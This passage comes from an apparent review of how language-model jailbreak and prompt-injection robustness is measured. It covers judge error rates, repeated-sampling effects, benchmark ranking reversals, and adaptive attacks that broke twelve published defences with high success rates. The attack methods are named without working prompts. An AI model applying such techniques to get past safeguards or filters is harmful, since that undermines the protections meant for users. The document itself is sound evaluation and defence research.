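Text attacks also lack a natural budget. For images, the budget keeps the true label the same. A language model should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the input, so there is no label to preserve. Testers therefore usually let the attacker write anything. The set Δ in the definition of robust accuracy contains every possible text, and researchers have no agreed rule for which successes count. If a user pastes in a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it, the model outputs harmful text, but Rando and colleagues point out that this reveals no meaningful new vulnerability.

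Testers of language models also lose a useful way to check their attacks. An attack on an image classifier must succeed if there is no limit on how much it can change the image, so an attack that still fails is faulty. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that even unlimited attacks on language models currently fail without considerable manual effort. The check therefore can't distinguish a faulty attack from the best automated ones available, since those fail too.

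Whether an attack succeeded is a matter of judgment, because "harmful" has no formal definition. Most researchers ask another language model, called a judge, to classify the responses. Many judges count anything other than a refusal as a success, even if the response is harmless. Human reviewers are not always more accurate, since those without expertise can't easily tell whether dangerous instructions would work. A defence that filters out the same responses the judge would flag also gets a near-perfect score, even if both miss many harmful ones. Some prompt injections can be measured without a judge, because a simulated office can record whether the model sent an email it shouldn't have.

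Finally, companies update commercial models without announcing what they changed. Schwinn and colleagues give the example of attacks that Zou and colleagues developed on open models in 2023, which also worked on the largest commercial models. Some of those commercial models soon resisted the attacks, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the models had become more robust or a filter now blocked those particular attacks. RobustBench's maintainers keep a copy of each verified model and can attack it again years later, but nobody outside the company can attack the earlier version of a commercial model once it has been changed.

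### How a judge's errors shift the result

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, calculate how an imperfect judge changes a measured success rate. Let α be the true rate, with one response per request. Let TPR be the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. On average,

measured rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

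In their example, two models are equally vulnerable, and the judge is equally accurate on both but makes different mistakes on each. The two flag rates below are calculated from the other figures.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Harmful responses flagged (TPR) | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless responses flagged (FPR) | 16% | 30% |
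| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

Model B looks 14 percentage points more vulnerable only because the judge flags its responses more readily. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a similar case from real tests, in which two judges often mistook a safe kind of response by Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error that was rare on other models.

Image tests can only overestimate a model's robustness, but errors by the judge can make a language model look either more or less robust than it is. A model that never gave a harmful response would still have a measured attack success rate of 30% if the judge mislabeled its harmless responses as often as it mislabels model B's.

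A tester who knows both flag rates can solve the equation for α. For model B, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 50%. But the rates can differ between models and between attacks, so people have to label a sample of responses for each combination of model and attack.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four common judges' classifications with human labels on 6,642 responses that four open models had given under five attacks. On samples balanced between harmful and harmless responses, the judges were on average only slightly more accurate than a coin flip.

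That result overstates how inaccurate judges are in general. The sample contains only responses that another automated judge had flagged, so it leaves out most plain refusals, which are easy to classify. The human labellers also assessed whether the model was willing to help, even if its instructions would fail in practice, so a judge built on another definition could disagree without being wrong. Still, flagged responses are the ones counted as successes in a reported success rate, so errors on them matter most.

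*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. In the example above, precision is 83% for model A and 75% for model B, so the corrected rates are 38% and 45%. This halves the gap between the models, but both rates are now too low because the correction removes false alarms without adding the harmful responses that the judge missed. Model A's corrected rate is further from the true 50% than its uncorrected rate was. The correction restores a lower bound on the true rate, because the corrected figure estimates only confirmed successes.

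### More attempts, higher success rates

A judge's false alarms accumulate when an attack makes many attempts and needs only one success. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, benefited disproportionately from such errors.

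Extra attempts raise an attack's success rate even with a perfect judge, just as restarts make PGD more likely to succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a comparison in which Huang and colleagues (2023) reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival. Huang's method could choose the best of 392 responses to each request, while the rival had one. If each response had only a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time, so the two figures don't show which method is better.

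Chouldechova and colleagues sent unmodified requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with a high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, the best had reached 88% on this model and most of the others had stayed below 60%. Simple repetition did about as well as the best method, though the figures are only roughly comparable because the judges weren't identical.

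They also found problems with the requests in that comparison. Ten of them were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules on political activities, and the published success rate for this category was over 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They judged that answering one of the ten would clearly violate the rules, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) varied the judge and the number of attempts. They ran eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests and scored the responses using keyword matching, a trained classifier, and a language model with written scoring rules. Keyword matching counts a response as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals. The table gives the average over the three models for three of the attacks, then the results for unmodified requests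 on Llama 2.

| Test | Keywords | Classifier | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack using translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| No attack, one response | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No attack, 100 responses | 100% | 80% | 50% |

The translation attack ranked first of the eight under two scoring methods and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read one model's 50 responses to it and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts such responses as successes because they contain no refusal.

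A ranking also reversed when the number of attempts changed. On the model Vicuna, with the language-model judge, an attack that rewrites requests succeeded on 64% of them with up to 25 responses per request, while DeepInception succeeded on 32% with one response. When both had up to five responses, the rewriting attack fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

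The last two rows of the table also matter for safety, because a tester who sends each request once can miss failures that a patient user would find without any special technique. Llama 2 refused every unmodified request when each was sent once, but when each was sent 100 times, half of them produced at least one response that the language-model judge classified as harmful. In an informal manual check, the share was about 42%.

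Nguyen and colleagues ran the full experiment only once and didn't validate their judge independently. With 50 requests, the sampling margin is up to 14 percentage points either way. That margin is too small to explain a drop from 96.0% to 2.7%, but it makes many of the smaller differences between attacks uninformative.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues measured how far published tests had overstated the robustness of language-model defences. They tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections, most of which had been introduced in papers reporting attack success rates near zero. The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or general-purpose attacks run with little computation. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence and ran them with ample resources.

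| Type of defence | Defences | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | over 95%, over 95%, 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100%, 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | over 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Hidden test of the input | Data Sentinel, MELON | over 80%, 95% |

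The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task, which was about as high as without the defence. MetaSecAlign had reported an attack success rate of 2% on the same benchmark where the adaptive attack reached 96%. Against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, the benchmark's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1%.

Against MELON, the same kind of search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it. The attack without this knowledge was enough to refute a claim of robustness, but it failed in many cases where an attack could succeed.

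More than 500 people also took part in a competition to defeat some of the defences. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the participants together succeeded in all of them. The search therefore failed in 31% of cases where a successful attack existed. This doesn't show that a typical person does better than the program, because it compares the combined efforts of hundreds of people with one search method. On image classifiers, by contrast, automated attacks found adversarial examples far more reliably than people could.

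Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so an automated judge's false positives can't explain the high success rates. They had found automated raters unreliable, partly because an attack can learn to fool the rater instead of the defence. Their sample is limited because they chose the defences to cover different techniques, not at random. The benchmarks also differ between defences, so the table can't be used to rank them. Nor did they measure how much effort it takes to break each defence. The 71% success rate against PIGuard could reflect a somewhat better defence or a search that stopped too early.

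### Simpler objectives or stronger attackers

Schwinn and colleagues think the field should study narrower problems whose results anyone can check. For example, a test could check whether an attacker can make a model use certain slurs, which a program can detect without a judge. They also propose training a model to reveal a secret key only in response to one hidden input, so that the tester knows a successful input exists, as in Zimmermann and colleagues' binarisation test. Schwinn and colleagues also want researchers to prefer open models and shared test code, and companies to keep fixed versions of commercial models available for research.

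Schwinn and colleagues discuss the main objection to narrow problems, which is that success on them may not carry over to real use. Image classifiers that resisted small l-infinity or l2 changes still failed when someone altered the colours. People found that slight rewording could defeat most leading safeguards on language models, a weakness that automated attacks had not revealed. A test limited to one kind of change could miss such weaknesses. Schwinn and colleagues therefore present narrow problems as a complement to realistic tests.

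Rando and colleagues largely agree and add that papers should state their purpose. An attack on a real product can be valuable even if nobody can define harm precisely, because it shows that a danger exists. Research that aims at scientific understanding needs a formally defined problem, like the one that small perturbation budgets provided for images. Rando and colleagues concede that others see the loss of such budgets as a sign that the field has matured, since researchers now work on real security problems instead of artificial ones.

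Nasr and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, who also worked on Rando's paper, put more weight on strong attackers. They compare evaluating language models to computer security, where experts write attacks for each system, and they recommend including human testers. This approach conflicts with the demand for reproducible tests. One of their attacks used a language model that isn't public, so outsiders can't repeat it exactly. Schwinn and colleagues want reviewers to discourage attacks without public code, but the near-zero success rates had come from public, fixed attacks.

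The conflict is smaller if the two kinds of test serve different purposes. A fixed test can compare similar defences, while an adaptive attack is needed to refute a claim of robustness, much as AutoAttack and handmade attacks complement each other for images. Schwinn and colleagues also consider adaptive attacks crucial, but they doubt that enough people will carry them out.

Outsiders broke more than 50 published image defences, but Schwinn and colleagues expected this to be rarer for language models, because the models are expensive to run and the attacks are inefficient. Such work has not stopped, since Nasr and colleagues published a re-attack on 12 defences eight months later. But their team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the competition offered $20,000 in prizes, which fits the prediction that many researchers would lack the resources. Automation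 could reduce the resources needed, since *Claudini* (2026) reports that an AI agent produced attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. Researchers would still need a reliable way to decide which attacks had succeeded.

Some recent work keeps the realistic task and tries to improve the measurement. Chouldechova and colleagues say success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same quantity, with the same rule for combining attempts, and each estimates it accurately. They ask researchers to report the judge's error rates separately for each model and attack. Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving unmodified requests as many attempts as the attack gets, and plotting the success rate against the number of attempts. Such a plot would show when a ranking depends on how many attempts the tester made, much as the curves that Scionis and colleagues use do for perturbation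 budgets.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes ReliableBench, a set of harmful requests on which judges make fewer mistakes. This makes comparisons more trustworthy while keeping some realistic requests. However, the set leaves out topics that are hard to judge, so a defence that does well on it could still be weak on those topics.
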